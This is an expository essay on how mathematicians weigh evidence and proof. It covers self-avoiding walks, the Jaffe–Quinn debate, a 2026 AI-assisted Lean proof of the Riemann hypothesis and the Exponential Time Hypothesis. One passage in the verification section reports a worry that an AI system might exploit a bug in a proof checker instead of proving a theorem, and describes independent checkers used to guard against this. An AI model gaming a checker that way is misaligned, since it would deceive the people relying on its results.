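The growth is by a factor of exactly 2 until a walk can go round a hexagon, and then it slows. In 1982 the physicist Bernard Nienhuis predicted that μ on this grid is

√(2 + √2) ≈ 1.847759

Nienhuis did not count walks. He studied a model in which loops that never touch cover part of the honeycomb, and each configuration has a weight of x for every edge in a loop and n for every loop. As n shrinks to 0 the loops disappear, and what remains of the model describes self-avoiding walks. He treated the loops as contour lines on a randomly rippling surface, and assumed that the ripples behave in a simple, well-understood way at large scales. This gave him a critical value of x, at which very long loops start to appear:

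1/√(2 + √(2 − n))

At n = 0 this is 1/μ. The assumption about the ripples had no proof, but the formula could be tested. At n = 1 the loop model is equivalent to the Ising model of magnetism, which physicists had solved exactly, and the formula gives the known value, 1/√3. *The surprising connection between exactly solved lattice models and discrete holomorphicity* (2012) reports that extensive counts of walks had confirmed the predicted μ to high precision, and that people generally believed it was exact.

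These reasons are much like Euler's for π²/6. The formula came from a derivation with a gap, agreed with a case that others had solved, and fitted accurate numerical values. Numerical agreement alone would have been weaker evidence, as the square grid shows. The mathematician Anthony Guttmann once proposed that μ for the square grid might be a solution of

13x⁴ − 7x² − 581 = 0

He had no derivation, only a match with the estimate of the time. The solution is 2.63815853034..., but a much more accurate calculation later gave 2.63815853033 to eleven decimals, so the formula is wrong at the twelfth digit.

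### The proof on the honeycomb

Duminil-Copin and Smirnov (2010), in *The connective constant of the honeycomb lattice equals √(2+√2)*, gave the first proof, 28 years after the prediction. If every walk of n steps has weight x^n, the total weight of all walks is finite when x is below 1/μ and infinite when x is above it. They therefore had to show that the change happens at 1/√(2 + √2), about 0.541.

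They considered walks inside a region that start on its boundary and stop halfway along an edge. Each walk contributes its weight multiplied by a complex number of size 1, whose angle is −5/8 of the total angle through which the walk has turned. F(z) is the sum of the contributions of all walks that stop at the midpoint z. For each point v of the grid, they multiplied the value of F at the midpoint of each of the three edges meeting at v by the direction from v to that midpoint, and added the results. The sum is zero because the walks fall into groups whose contributions cancel.

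- If a walk has used all three edges around v, it has gone out along one of them and returned along another. A second walk goes round the same loop in the other direction. The factor of 5/8 makes these two contributions cancel, whatever x is.
- Every other walk belongs to a group of three, which consists of a walk that stops just before v and the two walks that continue past v, one turning left and one turning right. Compared with the shorter walk, their contributions add up to 1 + 2x·cos(7π/8), which equals 1 − 2x·cos(π/8). This is zero only if x = 1/(2cos(π/8)), and 2cos(π/8) is √(2 + √2).

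Nienhuis's number therefore appears as the one weight at which the groups of three cancel.

When these equations are added for every v in the region, each midpoint inside it appears twice with opposite signs and drops out. Only walks that end on the boundary remain. For a region shaped like a strip with slanted ends, this gives

cos(3π/8)·A + B + cos(π/4)·E = 1

where A is the total weight of the walks that return to the side they started from, B of those that cross to the far side, and E of those that reach the ends. None of these totals can be negative, so B is at most 1 however wide the strip is. Any self-avoiding walk can be cut into pieces that each cross a strip, and the limit on B then shows that the total weight is finite for any smaller x. The same equation shows that B can't shrink too fast as the strip widens, which makes the total infinite for any larger x.

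The proof depends on the honeycomb and doesn't apply directly to the square grid. *Three theorems in discrete random geometry* (2011) calls it "something of a mystery" why certain results do not yet carry over to the square grid. The survey does extend the result to one closely related grid, in which small triangles replace the points of the honeycomb.

### What is known about 3/4

Nienhuis's methods also predicted that ν is 3/4 in two dimensions, and physicists later obtained the same value from conformal field theory. The clearest account of why it should be 3/4 comes from the mathematicians Gregory Lawler, Oded Schramm and Wendelin Werner. They assumed that as the grid becomes finer, a long self-avoiding walk inside a region approaches a continuous random curve, and that this limit is conformally invariant. This means that a map that preserves angles and takes one region to another also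 takes the random curve of the first region to the random curve of the second.

Schramm had found that conformally invariant random curves that continue in a natural way form a family, SLE(κ), with a single parameter κ. If you take all the self-avoiding walks in a region and keep only those that stay inside a smaller region, the result is the same as if you had started with the smaller region. Only the curve with κ = 8/3 has this property. SLE(κ) has dimension 1 + κ/8, which is 4/3 here, so a walk of width R passes through about R^(4/3) grid points, and the width of a walk of N steps is proportional to N^(3/4).

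Kennedy (2002) tested the conjecture in *Conformal Invariance and Stochastic Loewner Evolution Predictions for the 2D Self-Avoiding Walk* by simulating long walks in a half-plane and in a plane with a line cut out of it. His algorithm picks a random point on a walk, rotates or reflects everything beyond it, and keeps the new walk if it doesn't cross itself. The agreement with SLE was excellent. This is better evidence than the exponent alone, because the conjecture predicts whole distributions, and the simulations could have contradicted any of them.

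Without the assumption, mathematicians can prove very little. *On the probability that self-avoiding walk ends at a given point* (2013) cites a proof that the distance between a self-avoiding walk's start and end typically shrinks as a fraction of N. This doesn't show that ν is less than 1, because a distance of N/ln N would also shrink as a fraction of N. Duminil-Copin and Smirnov proved only about half of the equations that would determine F completely. They have one equation for each point of a grid that has three edges for every two points. They explain that proving the other half would imply convergence to SLE(8/3) and therefore settle the matter.

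In September 2026, *Self-avoiding trails in two and three dimensions* still described the value 3/4 as conjectured. A month later, in *Conformal invariance of the six-vertex model's height function*, Averous, Duminil-Copin and colleagues (2026) proved conformal invariance for a range of models of arrows on a grid. Their list of the few earlier proofs includes the Ising model and one kind of percolation but not the self-avoiding walk. In a second paper, *Conformal invariance of the planar four-state Potts model and its random-cluster representation*, they call such proofs "remarkably scarce".

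### Jaffe and Quinn's proposal

In 1993 a physicist could publish an argument like Nienhuis's without apology, while a mathematician who did so might have been accused of claiming a theorem without proving it. In *Theoretical mathematics*, Jaffe and Quinn (1993) wanted rules for work that falls between the two professions. They likened speculative mathematics to theoretical physics, and proof to experiment. Physicists can leave "contact with reality" to experiment, they wrote, but mathematicians have no laboratory and must rely on proof. They suggested that physicists should think of mathematicians as "intellectual experimentalists".

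Jaffe and Quinn accepted speculation but worried that people would present it as finished work. Other researchers would then not know which results they could rely on, and nobody would want to fill in a proof if the person who announced the result had already taken the credit. They asked authors to call unproved results conjectures or predictions, and to say in the title or abstract that the work was theoretical. They also wanted a major share of the credit to go to whoever supplied the proof.

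Nienhuis's prediction fits this proposal well. Later writers consistently say that he "predicted" the constant or derived it non-rigorously. Duminil-Copin and Smirnov name him and his method in their abstract, and mathematicians credit the two of them with the theorem. The problem stayed attractive for 28 years because mathematicians knew that a proof was missing. The delay seems to have come from the lack of a suitable tool rather than a lack of reward.

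Jaffe and Quinn's proposal is less useful for comparing one conjecture with another. Flory's argument and the derivation from conformal invariance both lead to 3/4, and both would be labeled "theoretical". Readers also need to know what each unproved claim depends on, which the label leaves out. Flory's reasoning fails when the problem changes slightly, while conformal invariance is a precise assumption that has passed detailed tests, and a proof of it would establish the exponent.

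Labeling a result as unproved also depends on the author knowing that the argument is incomplete. Ramanujan thought he had proved his formula for the primes. *Formula for the Mean Square Displacement Exponent of the Self-Avoiding Walk*, a 2001 preprint, states a formula for ν in every dimension as a theorem. In two, three and four dimensions the formula is 1/4 + 1/d. This gives the expected values of 3/4 in two dimensions and 1/2 in four, but in three it gives 7/12, or about 0.5833, which simulations rule out. Specialists went on treating 3/4 as unproved, but an outsider who found the preprint first would have seen the word "theorem" and nothing to suggest caution.

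### The responses and Thurston's essay

In 1994 the American Mathematical Society published a collection of replies, *Responses to "Theoretical Mathematics"*. Michael Atiyah, who had worked closely with physicists, agreed that people should distinguish proofs from heuristic arguments but found the article's tone too authoritarian. He thought new ideas were bound to be dubious at first. Saunders Mac Lane, by contrast, insisted that mathematics rests on proof and need not copy physics. Another contributor objected that "theoretical mathematics" already exists and "is called 'applied mathematics'". The collection also includes a complaint that Jaffe and Quinn seemed to want "to collect a toll" on one of the few good bridges between the subjects.

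The history of the self-avoiding walk gives some support to this complaint. The honeycomb constant and the value 3/4 both came from physics, and they gave mathematicians specific results to try to prove. If a journal had refused Nienhuis's paper until he could justify his assumption about the rippling surface, the refusal would have delayed both by decades. But Jaffe and Quinn asked for unproved results to be described honestly, not refused, and calling a prediction a prediction is a small burden on its author. Mac Lane's standard is right about what counts as a theorem, but it does not help mathematicians decide which of several unproved exponents to work on.

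Jaffe and Quinn had cited the work of the geometer William Thurston as a warning because he had announced a major theorem without publishing a full proof. In *On proof and progress in mathematics*, Thurston (1994) objected that they had put all of mathematics on "a one-dimensional scale (speculation versus rigor)". He argued that mathematicians succeed when they help people understand mathematics and think about it more clearly, and that the number of theorems they prove is a poor measure of this.

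Jaffe and Quinn feared that unproved claims would kill a field, but Thurston had seen a field decline after he proved theorems in it. As a young man he quickly proved a series of results about foliations, which are ways of dividing a space into layers. Within a few years other mathematicians were leaving the field and warning students away from it, partly because they thought he was leaving little for others to prove. Later, when he worked on three-dimensional spaces, he put more effort into teaching others how he thought, and the subject grew.

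A proof that nobody could follow would do badly by Thurston's measure, however secure it was. Duminil-Copin and Smirnov's proof is valuable for more than its certainty, because it shows where √(2 + √2) comes from, in a calculation that a reader can check with a little trigonometry, and it gave other mathematicians a new tool. The account based on SLE(8/3) also does well, although it is not a complete proof, because it explains why the exponent is 3/4 and what else should be true of the walk.

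Flory's argument is a harder case for Thurston's view. It is short, memorable and easy to apply, and it pictures stretching competing with crowding. Someone who learns it will probably feel that they understand why the exponent is 3/4 in two dimensions. But the same picture gives a slightly wrong exponent, 0.6, in three dimensions, makes the distances far too uniform, and fails for chains with a slightly different repulsion. The feeling of understanding can be as misleading as the feeling of certainty. People discovered these limits only by comparing the argument with simulations and more careful calculations.

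Thurston could reply that he meant the kind of understanding that a community has tested by working with it, and physicists did test Flory's argument this way. That reply would bring his position closer to Jaffe and Quinn's than his essay suggests, because the testing depends on researchers telling one another which steps they have justified.

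## The Riemann hypothesis, believed for 167 years and proved in 2026

Until November 2026, most specialists believed the Riemann hypothesis on several kinds of evidence but nobody could prove it, much as with the exponent 3/4 for self-avoiding walks. Then Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof he had found with Claude, the company's AI system. Computers could check the whole proof, but nobody had read it.

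### What the hypothesis says

The hypothesis limits how far π(x), the number of primes up to x, can stray from the estimate li(x). Lowell Schoenfeld showed in 1976 that if it is true, the gap is smaller than

√x · ln x / (8π)

for every x from 2,657 upwards, where this π is the one used for circles. The converse also holds, so anyone who proved this limit would have proved the hypothesis.

| x | Gap between li(x) and π(x) | Largest gap the hypothesis allows |
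|---|---|---|
| 10^6 | 130 | 550 |
| 10^9 | 1,701 | 26,000 |
| 10^12 | 38,263 | 1.1 million |
| 10^15 | 1,052,619 | 43.5 million |

The actual gaps are well below this limit, but mathematicians could not prove anything close to it. As late as 2025, they could not even show that the gap eventually stays below x^0.999.

Bernhard Riemann stated the hypothesis in 1859 in terms of the zeros of the zeta function. The function has zeros at −2, −4, −6 and so on, which have little effect on the primes. All its other zeros are complex numbers a + bi whose real part, a, is between 0 and 1. The hypothesis is that a is always 1/2, so that these zeros lie on one vertical line.

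The waves that Ramanujan left out of his formula connect the two versions, because a zero with real part a makes a wave that grows roughly like x^a. If every real part is 1/2, every wave grows roughly like √x. The zeros are symmetric about the line, so a zero with real part 0.25 would have a partner with real part 0.75. At x = 10^100, that partner's wave would be on the scale of 10^75, while the waves from zeros on the line would be on the scale of 10^50.

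### Why most number theorists believed it

Riemann called the hypothesis very probable and said he had set the search for a proof aside after a few brief attempts. His paper contains no numerical evidence. In 1932, Carl Ludwig Siegel's study of Riemann's private notes showed that Riemann had calculated several zeros by hand with an efficient formula that nobody else knew. He had more evidence for his belief than his readers could see, as Ramanujan may have had for his.

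Computers later took the calculation much further. On the line, multiplying the zeta function by a suitable factor gives a real number that changes sign as it passes through a zero, so each sign change marks a zero. A separate formula gives the total number of zeros up to a given height, on or off the line. Up to height 100 there are 29 sign changes and the formula gives 29 zeros, so all of them are on the line. David Platt and Tim Trudgian extended this check to height 3 × 10^12 in 2021, covering more than 12 trillion zeros.

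An exception just above that height would have been very hard to notice in any other way, because the size of a wave is inversely proportional to the height of its zero. If a zero at height 3 × 10^12 had real part 0.6, its wave would not be as large as the wave from the lowest zeros until x reached about 10^113.

Mathematicians could also prove, without computing the zeros, that many of them lie on the line. G. H. Hardy proved in 1914 that infinitely many do, and in 1989 Brian Conrey proved that at least 40% do. By 2026 the figure had risen only to 41.6%. Even a percentage close to 100 would have allowed exceptions, because infinitely many zeros can make up 0% of the total.

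The most persuasive evidence came from a similar problem that mathematicians had already solved. The equation y² = x³ + x + 1 can be studied using only remainders on division by a prime p. When p is 5, it has 8 solutions, two each for x = 0, 2, 3 and 4. The expected number is about p, and Helmut Hasse proved in the 1930s that for equations of this kind the actual number differs from p by at most 2√p, which is about 4.5 when p is 5. André Weil extended the result to all curves in the 1940s, and Pierre Deligne extended it to shapes of higher dimension in 1974. Like the Riemann hypothesis, these theorems limit an error to about the size of a square root, and the limit follows from the position of the zeros of a kind of zeta function. By the standard of Nappo and colleagues, this analogy had a strong bridge.

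Number theorists also often prove a result by assuming the hypothesis and later find a proof that doesn't need it. In *Mathematicians Edge Closer to Solving a 'Million Dollar' Math Problem*, the number theorist Lola Thompson says that the success of this method convinces many mathematicians that the hypothesis is true. For example, in 1997 four mathematicians assumed the generalised Riemann hypothesis, which covers Dirichlet L-functions as well as the zeta function, and proved the theorem on sums of three primes that Helfgott proved without it in 2013. This is modest evidence by Pólya's rule, because the theorem would still hold if a few zeros lay off the critical line. In the early twentieth century, mathematicians answered a question of Gauss's about quadratic forms by deriving the same result first from the generalised hypothesis and then from its negation.

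A further clue came from random matrices, which are square tables of random numbers. Suppose a table has a and b in its first row and b and c in its second. Its two eigenvalues, the factors by which it stretches certain directions, differ by

√((a − c)² + 4b²)

The expression under the root can't be negative, so the eigenvalues are real. They coincide only if a = c and b = 0, so eigenvalues that nearly coincide are rare. Hugh Montgomery found in the early 1970s that the zeros of the zeta function also seem to lie close together only rarely, and Odlyzko's calculations in the 1980s closely matched the predictions for one type of random matrix. If the heights of the zeros were the eigenvalues of some object of this type, they would be real, and the hypothesis would follow. But nobody found such an object, and the zeros whose spacing Odlyzko measured were already known to be on the line. The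 agreement suggested why the hypothesis might be true but was otherwise weak evidence for it.

### Why some doubted it

Littlewood, who had shown that li(x) does not stay larger than π(x) forever, wrote in 1962 that he believed the Riemann hypothesis to be false because he saw no evidence for it and could imagine no reason for it to be true. Alan Turing ran one of the first computer searches in 1950, hoping to find a zero off the critical line. Odlyzko, who had computed far more zeros than Turing, declined to take a side and told the writer John Derbyshire that the hypothesis was either true or it wasn't.

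These doubts were reasonable at the time. The formula for the number of zeros up to height T is slightly off at most heights, and Atle Selberg proved that its typical error grows like √(ln ln T). Irregularities in the zeros therefore grow so slowly that 12 trillion zeros are a small sample, as 10^16 cases were for the Mertens conjecture. The typical error does not reach ten times its size at T = 3 × 10^12 until T exceeds 10^(10^100).

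There were also near misses. Around height 7,005, the zeta function crosses zero twice in quick succession and gets only about 0.004 away from it in between. If it had turned back slightly earlier, two zeros would have left the line. In 1936, Harold Davenport and Hans Heilbronn described a function that has the same kind of symmetry as the zeta function and many zeros on the line, but also has zeros off it, including one at a height of about 86. Unlike the zeta function, their function can't be written as a product over the primes. Symmetry alone therefore could not explain the pattern, and a proof would have to use the primes.

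Littlewood's complaint that there was no evidence for the Riemann hypothesis was much less fair in 2020 than in 1962, because most of the best evidence came after 1962. Gowers reported in 2023 that his colleagues were a little less sure of the hypothesis than of Goldbach's conjecture, which seems about right given what people knew then.

### How far off a proof seemed

People believed the hypothesis without expecting a proof. In May 2026 Scientific American published an article about the problem titled *The million-dollar math problem hardly anyone is trying to solve*. That August, Anthropic announced that an unreleased version of Claude had raised the share of zeros proved to lie on the critical line from 41.6% to 67.2%, according to Channel Insider's *Unreleased Claude Model Makes Breakthrough on 167-Year-Old Math Problem*. Anthropic said the result was an unintended by-product of a request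 about the hypothesis itself, and did not expect the same techniques to lead to a proof. Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* judged the hypothesis "no closer to being solved than it was a week ago".

Forecasters were just as wrong about the timing. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, shows that as late as July, users of the forecasting site Metaculus expected a proof in the 2040s, and that just before the proof appeared they expected one around 2035. He acknowledges that some of them had not updated their forecasts for a while. When someone asked Claude how likely a proof was within a 40-day window, it answered 0.05% and called anything above 0.5% badly miscalibrated.

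The mathematicians' evidence about the primes helped them judge whether the hypothesis was true, but almost none of it helped them judge how hard it would be to prove. The forecasters had only the record of past failures, which was a poor guide once AI systems had begun to do much of the work.

### The announcement and the argument

On 20 November 2026 Alpöge posted a four-page note and an archive of about 17 million lines of Lean containing proofs of the Riemann hypothesis and its generalisation to Dirichlet L-functions. He did not publish a paper, because the written version he had generated ran to more than 250,000 pages and he thought it would be wrong to release something so unreadable. He admitted that he was presenting the argument before he had mastered the mathematics around it.

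The proof builds on an argument that Sergei Stepanov found in 1969 for curves over remainders, like the one with 8 solutions. Stepanov constructed a polynomial that is zero many times over at every solution, as (x − 2)³ is zero three times over at 2. The number of repeats is called the multiplicity. A polynomial can't have more zeros than its degree, counting repeats, so if its degree is 100 and it is zero ten times over at each solution, there are at most ten solutions. A high multiplicity therefore gives a sharp limit.

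Stepanov's method gives only an upper limit on the number of solutions, but comparing two equations gives a lower limit too. Modulo 5, y² = x³ + x + 1 has 8 solutions and y² = 2(x³ + x + 1) has 2. The counts must add up to 10, because each of the five values of x gives either two solutions to one equation or one solution to each. An upper limit on one count therefore gives a lower limit on the other.

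Ordinary whole numbers have no obvious equivalent of multiplicity, whereas differentiating a polynomial reveals the multiplicity of its roots. For example, (x − 2)³ and its first two derivatives are all zero at 2. Alpöge compared the difficulty to having to differentiate whole numbers.

*The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), an illustrated guide to the Lean files, divides the argument into one hard estimate and two better-known steps. The estimate concerns a sum over the primes and their powers up to a limit y, in which each power n of a prime p contributes ln p × (y/n − 1). For y = 10, the contributions of 2, 3, 4, 5, 7, 8 and 9 add up to 9.114. The smooth formula y ln y − 1.5772y accounts for 7.254 of this and the constant ln 2π for another 1.838, leaving a remainder of 0.023. If the Riemann hypothesis is true, the remainder stays within about 0.046√y,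 which is 0.146 for y = 10.

Alpöge's proof bounds certain combinations of such remainders from above, over long ranges of y that begin as far out as one likes. An upper bound is again enough, this time because a zero with real part greater than 1/2 would add swings larger than √y in both directions, and the upward swings would break the bound somewhere in one of the ranges. So no zero lies to the right of the line, and by symmetry none lies to the left.

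### Guesses along the way

Alpöge's note, much of which Mowshowitz reprints, describes two guesses that turned out well. To replace multiplicity, he and Claude used a long chain of theta lifts, which are operations that turn one highly symmetric function into another. For a sum over numbers up to X, Claude suggested a chain of length √X. Alpöge expected this to make fellow mathematicians fall out of their chairs, but added, "And yet, what else could it be?"

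Stepanov's argument makes the suggestion less mysterious. There the best multiplicity is about √p, and the error in the count is about p divided by the multiplicity, which is also about √p. Applying the same proportions to a sum of length X gives √X. Euler used the same kind of analogy when he treated the sine as a polynomial, and this one could have failed for the same reason, since whole numbers are not polynomials. Because the reasoning can be stated, the suggestion was closer to a heuristic argument than to an intuition.

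Alpöge described his other guess as an intuition, which "insists it will be massively simplified, likely immediately". Five days later Luke Sernau, working with Claude and colleagues at Anthropic, posted a Lean proof of the same theorems in about 300,000 lines, with a compact edition of about 76,000. The readable edition is less than a fiftieth of the length of the original. The guess was right about length, but Sernau's version rewrites Alpöge's argument rather than replacing it. Alpöge also expected short arguments to follow, but nobody had announced one by early December.

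He also felt sure of success before he had a proof. He wrote that once he and Claude had obtained a multiplicity of two, where earlier versions had only one, they were going to win. The timeline in the note begins on 6 October with an OpenAI result related to Stepanov's method and ends on 16 November, so at most six weeks passed between the feeling and the proof.

The note is weak evidence about how reliable such feelings are. Alpöge wrote it within days of succeeding, and on a colleague's advice he left out a longer account of the confusion along the way. Readers therefore learn about the hunches that worked but not the ones he and Claude dropped. Hadamard made the same complaint about the questionnaires of his day. Alpöge also said that Claude supplied the timeline and that he was paraphrasing Claude's summary of the parts he understood least.

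### What the computers checked

Claimed proofs of the Riemann hypothesis appear every year, and almost all are wrong (Maier, *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026), so readers in November 2026 needed a good reason to treat this one differently. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026), published a day after the release, gave them one by certifying the proof as correct. Volunteers had first checked four things from a list in *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (Xena, 2026), a post on the mathematician Kevin Buzzard's blog.

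The volunteers had to make sure that the Lean statement correctly expresses the Riemann hypothesis. Buzzard gives the example of someone writing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean as "for all natural numbers a, b, c and n, with n at least 3, aⁿ + bⁿ is not cⁿ". Lean accepts this as a statement, but it is false, because Lean counts 0 as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Similar mistakes could make a statement trivially true, and then a valid proof of it would not prove the intended theorem.

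For the Riemann hypothesis this check was unusually easy, because Mathlib, the shared library, already contained the statement, and experts had vetted it before Alpöge's proof existed. The statement is that if the zeta function is zero at a complex number s, and s is neither 1 nor one of −2, −4, −6 and so on, then the real part of s is 1/2. It excludes 1 because the zeta function is infinite there, while Lean requires every function to have a value everywhere. Two separate programs confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matches Mathlib's statement exactly.

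Other recent results are much harder to read. Buzzard describes a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists all the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. The theorem's formal statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and he had met nobody who claimed to have checked the hardest of them carefully. Of 290 results that OpenAI released with Lean code in October, about 38 have code that does not state the paper's main theorem.

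Number 10's *Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), a blog post critical of the AI proof, reports that some of the archive's intermediate definitions are vacuous, meaning that nothing satisfies them or that they impose no condition. The final statement uses only Mathlib's definitions. If it used the vacuous ones, the problem would be serious. A vacuous definition inside the proof can make a lemma useless, but it can't help to derive a false conclusion, because the checker uses the definition as written, whatever its name suggests. These definitions matter more to people who want to learn from the archive.

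The volunteers also had to show that the code compiles and that no step is missing. Rubinstein, who with Sarnak calculated how often π(x) exceeds li(x), ran his own check on computers at the University of Waterloo and describes it in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). All 175,187 files compiled, and the theorems depended only on Lean's three standard axioms, which nearly all of Mathlib uses. One treats two statements as equal if each implies the other, another allows a choice of an element from any nonempty collection, and the third lets one treat equivalent objects as identical. A missing step would have appeared as an additional axiom.

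The remaining risk was a fault in Lean itself. AI systems had become good at finding bugs in proof checkers during 2026, and some people worried that an AI asked for a proof might exploit a bug instead of proving the theorem (Breitner 2026, *Riemann con leche*). Breitner, who works on Lean, had never seen an AI system do this without being asked to. He and others still wanted several separately written checkers, because a bug in one would probably not be in another.

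Rubinstein ran a second checker, nanoda, on the 1,484,729 definitions and lemmas that the theorems depend on, and it found no errors. Volunteers also ran Breitner's con-leche, a checker formally proved never to accept a false statement if standard set theory is consistent. All of them worked from an exported file containing only the proof, so that no hidden program in the archive could interfere. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, notes that the proof could be wrong only if all the checkers had failed.

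This makes the machine check better evidence than agreement among several human referees usually is, since referees with the same training can miss the same error. The check still depends on people having read the statement correctly, which in this case meant reading a few lines that many specialists had already studied.

### Learning why it is true

Nobody could yet explain in ordinary mathematical language why the hard estimate holds. Rubinstein began writing an exposition for the case of the zeta function with the help of three AI systems. The first version, dated 21 November, had 164 pages, and the next day's had 265. The exposition derives the hypothesis from one main inequality, which it reduces to thirteen claims in classical terms. It does not fully prove any of the thirteen, and it relies on the Lean files for some of what it needs. On 1 December, hundreds of mathematicians crowded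 into a Cambridge lecture theatre to hear the number theorist Jack Thorne explain the proof, as Plus Maths reports.

Some mathematicians thought Alpöge should have waited. Brian Conrad, a number theorist at Stanford, told the New York Times that it was "frankly completely outrageous" for Alpöge to release a proof he did not fully understand. In *Initial Thoughts on RH*, the number theorist Frank Calegari, writing as Persiflage (2026), quotes the remark and disagrees, asking whether Alpöge should have thrown the proof in the trash. He thinks Conrad's attitude belongs to a time when a proof could not exist unless its author understood it, which is no longer the case.

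Calegari compares Alpöge to someone who finds a book in an endless library and takes it off the shelf, so that everyone can now try to read it. After a reader objected, he agreed that the comparison gives Alpöge too little credit and said he did not know how to judge the achievement. The comparison leaves out the weeks Alpöge spent choosing the setting where the method might work. But Calegari's main point does not depend on it. Withholding a correct proof until its finder understood it would have kept everyone else from studying it too.

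The philosophers Silvia De Toffoli and Eamon Duede go further than Conrad. In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, they argue that a proof must be something people can share and understand, and must give them insight, a definition the Lean files don't meet. They point out that proofs written by mathematicians are often incomplete and contain small mistakes, so freedom from error can't be what makes proofs valuable.

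If the Lean files are not a proof, as their definition implies, then mathematicians now know that the Riemann hypothesis is true although nobody has proved it. Most mathematicians would find that strange, though Paseau would not. It is simpler to keep the usual definition of a proof, a chain of steps that others can check, and to say that this proof does not yet explain much. One of Calegari's readers noted that no single person understands the whole classification of finite simple groups either, yet mathematicians accept it. De Toffoli and Duede are still right that insight was a large part of what people wanted from a proof, as Thurston argued in 1994.

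### Masullo's manuscript

On the day of Alpöge's announcement, Ravi Vakil, a Stanford mathematician and president of the American Mathematical Society, released a draft by Alessandro Masullo that aims to prove the generalised Riemann hypothesis. In *Hurried Announcement*, Vakil (2026) wrote that Masullo had worked without AI, that Conrad had examined the argument for months and sent extensive comments, and that "it is so far looking good". Vakil had hoped to bring Masullo to Stanford for a year to polish the writing before announcing anything. *Stanford Professor Releases Draft Claiming General Riemann Hypothesis Proof* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the draft has 940 pages and that Masullo said it reflects twelve years of work.

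The manuscript is not yet a proof. Number 10 quotes Conrad describing it as "undergoing major revision". IANS (2026) reported that several mathematicians had found problems in the draft with the help of AI models, and that Vakil said Masullo would have to resolve them before anyone could accept the argument. Mowshowitz writes that Masullo himself says the manuscript is far from ready. Calegari was sceptical of the draft, partly because of second-hand reports that he told readers to treat with great caution. But he gave little weight to the AI-generated lists of errors, because AI systems often raise serious-sounding objections to things an author can easily fix.

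It would be unfair to judge Masullo as though he had announced a finished theorem, because he and his colleagues had planned the slow review that Jaffe and Quinn would have wanted, and the draft came out early because of someone else's announcement. Calegari blamed Vakil's post, which seemed to lend the society president's authority to the draft and encouraged newspapers to describe a battle between people and machines.

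Alpöge's proof of the hypothesis does not show that Masullo's argument is sound, because a flawed argument can reach a true conclusion. Long arguments about the hypothesis also risk circularity, since dozens of statements that look quite different from it, such as Schoenfeld's bound on the gap between π(x) and li(x), are equivalent to it. An author who uses one of them without proving it has assumed the conclusion. Every statement in such an argument may be true, so numerical tests can't expose this mistake, and reviewers have to check how each step is proved.

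If Masullo can complete the argument, it could still be very valuable as a second proof of the theorem, by an author who understands it. Calegari writes that Masullo would deserve praise even if his ideas only led others to a new proof.

### What the proof added

The proof barely changed the beliefs about primes of someone who was already 99% sure of the Riemann hypothesis. Every prediction that relied on the hypothesis stays the same. But the proof settled the question for anyone who shared Littlewood's or Odlyzko's doubts, and it ruled out an exception too far out for computers to check.

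The larger change was to the many results that assume the hypothesis. In Science News' *Here's why we care about attempts to prove the Riemann hypothesis*, the mathematician Ken Ono says that a proof would mean "many results that are believed to be true will be known to be true". For example, Gary Miller devised a fast test for primes in 1976 that was certain to be right only if the generalised hypothesis was true. Eric Bach later showed that, on the same assumption, it is enough to run the test on n for every base up to 2(ln n)², which is fewer than a million bases for a 300-digit number. Programs that did this were already giving the right answers, and the proof now guarantees those answers.

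The guarantee extends only to what the five Lean theorems cover, so Goldbach's conjecture and Stieltjes's claim about the Mertens function remain open.

Littlewood complained that he could imagine no reason for the hypothesis to be true, and the proof has not yet supplied one. If the archive contains a reason, mathematicians will have to extract it. Calegari ended his post by saying that the work on the hypothesis can now begin. One test of mathematicians' understanding will be whether they can predict which other functions the method works for. Alpöge expects the method to prove the extended Riemann hypothesis, which concerns zeta functions for larger number systems, but said this would take more time.

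## The Exponential Time Hypothesis and other expert beliefs tested in 2026

The Riemann hypothesis turned out as most specialists expected, but the Exponential Time Hypothesis did not. Computer scientists had built other results on it since 1999, but in October 2026 OpenAI and then Anthropic published algorithms that disprove it.

### 3-SAT and the hypothesis

The hypothesis is about a puzzle called 3-SAT. A 3-SAT formula has variables, each of which can be true or false, and a list of clauses. Each clause gives three options, at least one of which must hold. Here is a formula with three variables and four clauses:

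- x or y or z
- not x or not y or z
- x or not y or not z
- not x or y or not z

The question is whether some choice of values satisfies every clause. Each clause above rules out one of the eight possible choices; the first rules out making x, y and z all false. Four choices remain, including x true with y and z false, so the formula has a solution. Three variables allow eight such clauses, and a formula with all eight would have no solution.

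Each extra variable doubles the number of choices. With 100 variables, a computer that tried a trillion choices per second would need about 40 billion years to try them all. In 1985 Burkhard Monien and Ewald Speckenmeyer published a faster method, which Cook (2026) describes in *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False*. Its running time grows like 1.618^n instead of 2^n, where n is the number of variables. That would cut the 40 billion years to roughly 25 years. Later researchers lowered the base to 4/3 and then to about 1.307.

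Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed in 1999 that the base can never get arbitrarily close to 1. *Running-Time Lower Bounds under FPT ≠ W[1]* (2026) gives the original form, in which there is a constant c above 0 such that no algorithm solves every 3-SAT formula in time 2^(cn), ignoring factors polynomial in the formula's length. A base of 1.618 corresponds to c = 0.69 and a base of 1.307 to c = 0.39. Refuting the hypothesis requires showing that 3-SAT can be solved in time 2^(cn) for every positive c.

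### Why researchers trusted it

Decades of work had produced faster algorithms for 3-SAT, but all of them still took exponential time. This gave the Exponential Time Hypothesis only limited support, because the base of the exponential had fallen from 2 to 1.618 to 1.307 and could have been approaching either a limit above 1 or 1 itself.

The hypothesis also implied that hundreds of other problems were hard. Researchers showed this with reductions, which translate any 3-SAT formula into another problem, so that a fast method for that problem would give a fast method for 3-SAT. A fast enough algorithm for almost any of these problems could have refuted the hypothesis, but nobody found one. Some predictions also matched known algorithms closely. For many problems on planar networks, which can be drawn without crossing lines, the best algorithms take time 2^(c√n) for some constant c, and the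 hypothesis implied that nobody could improve on the √n.

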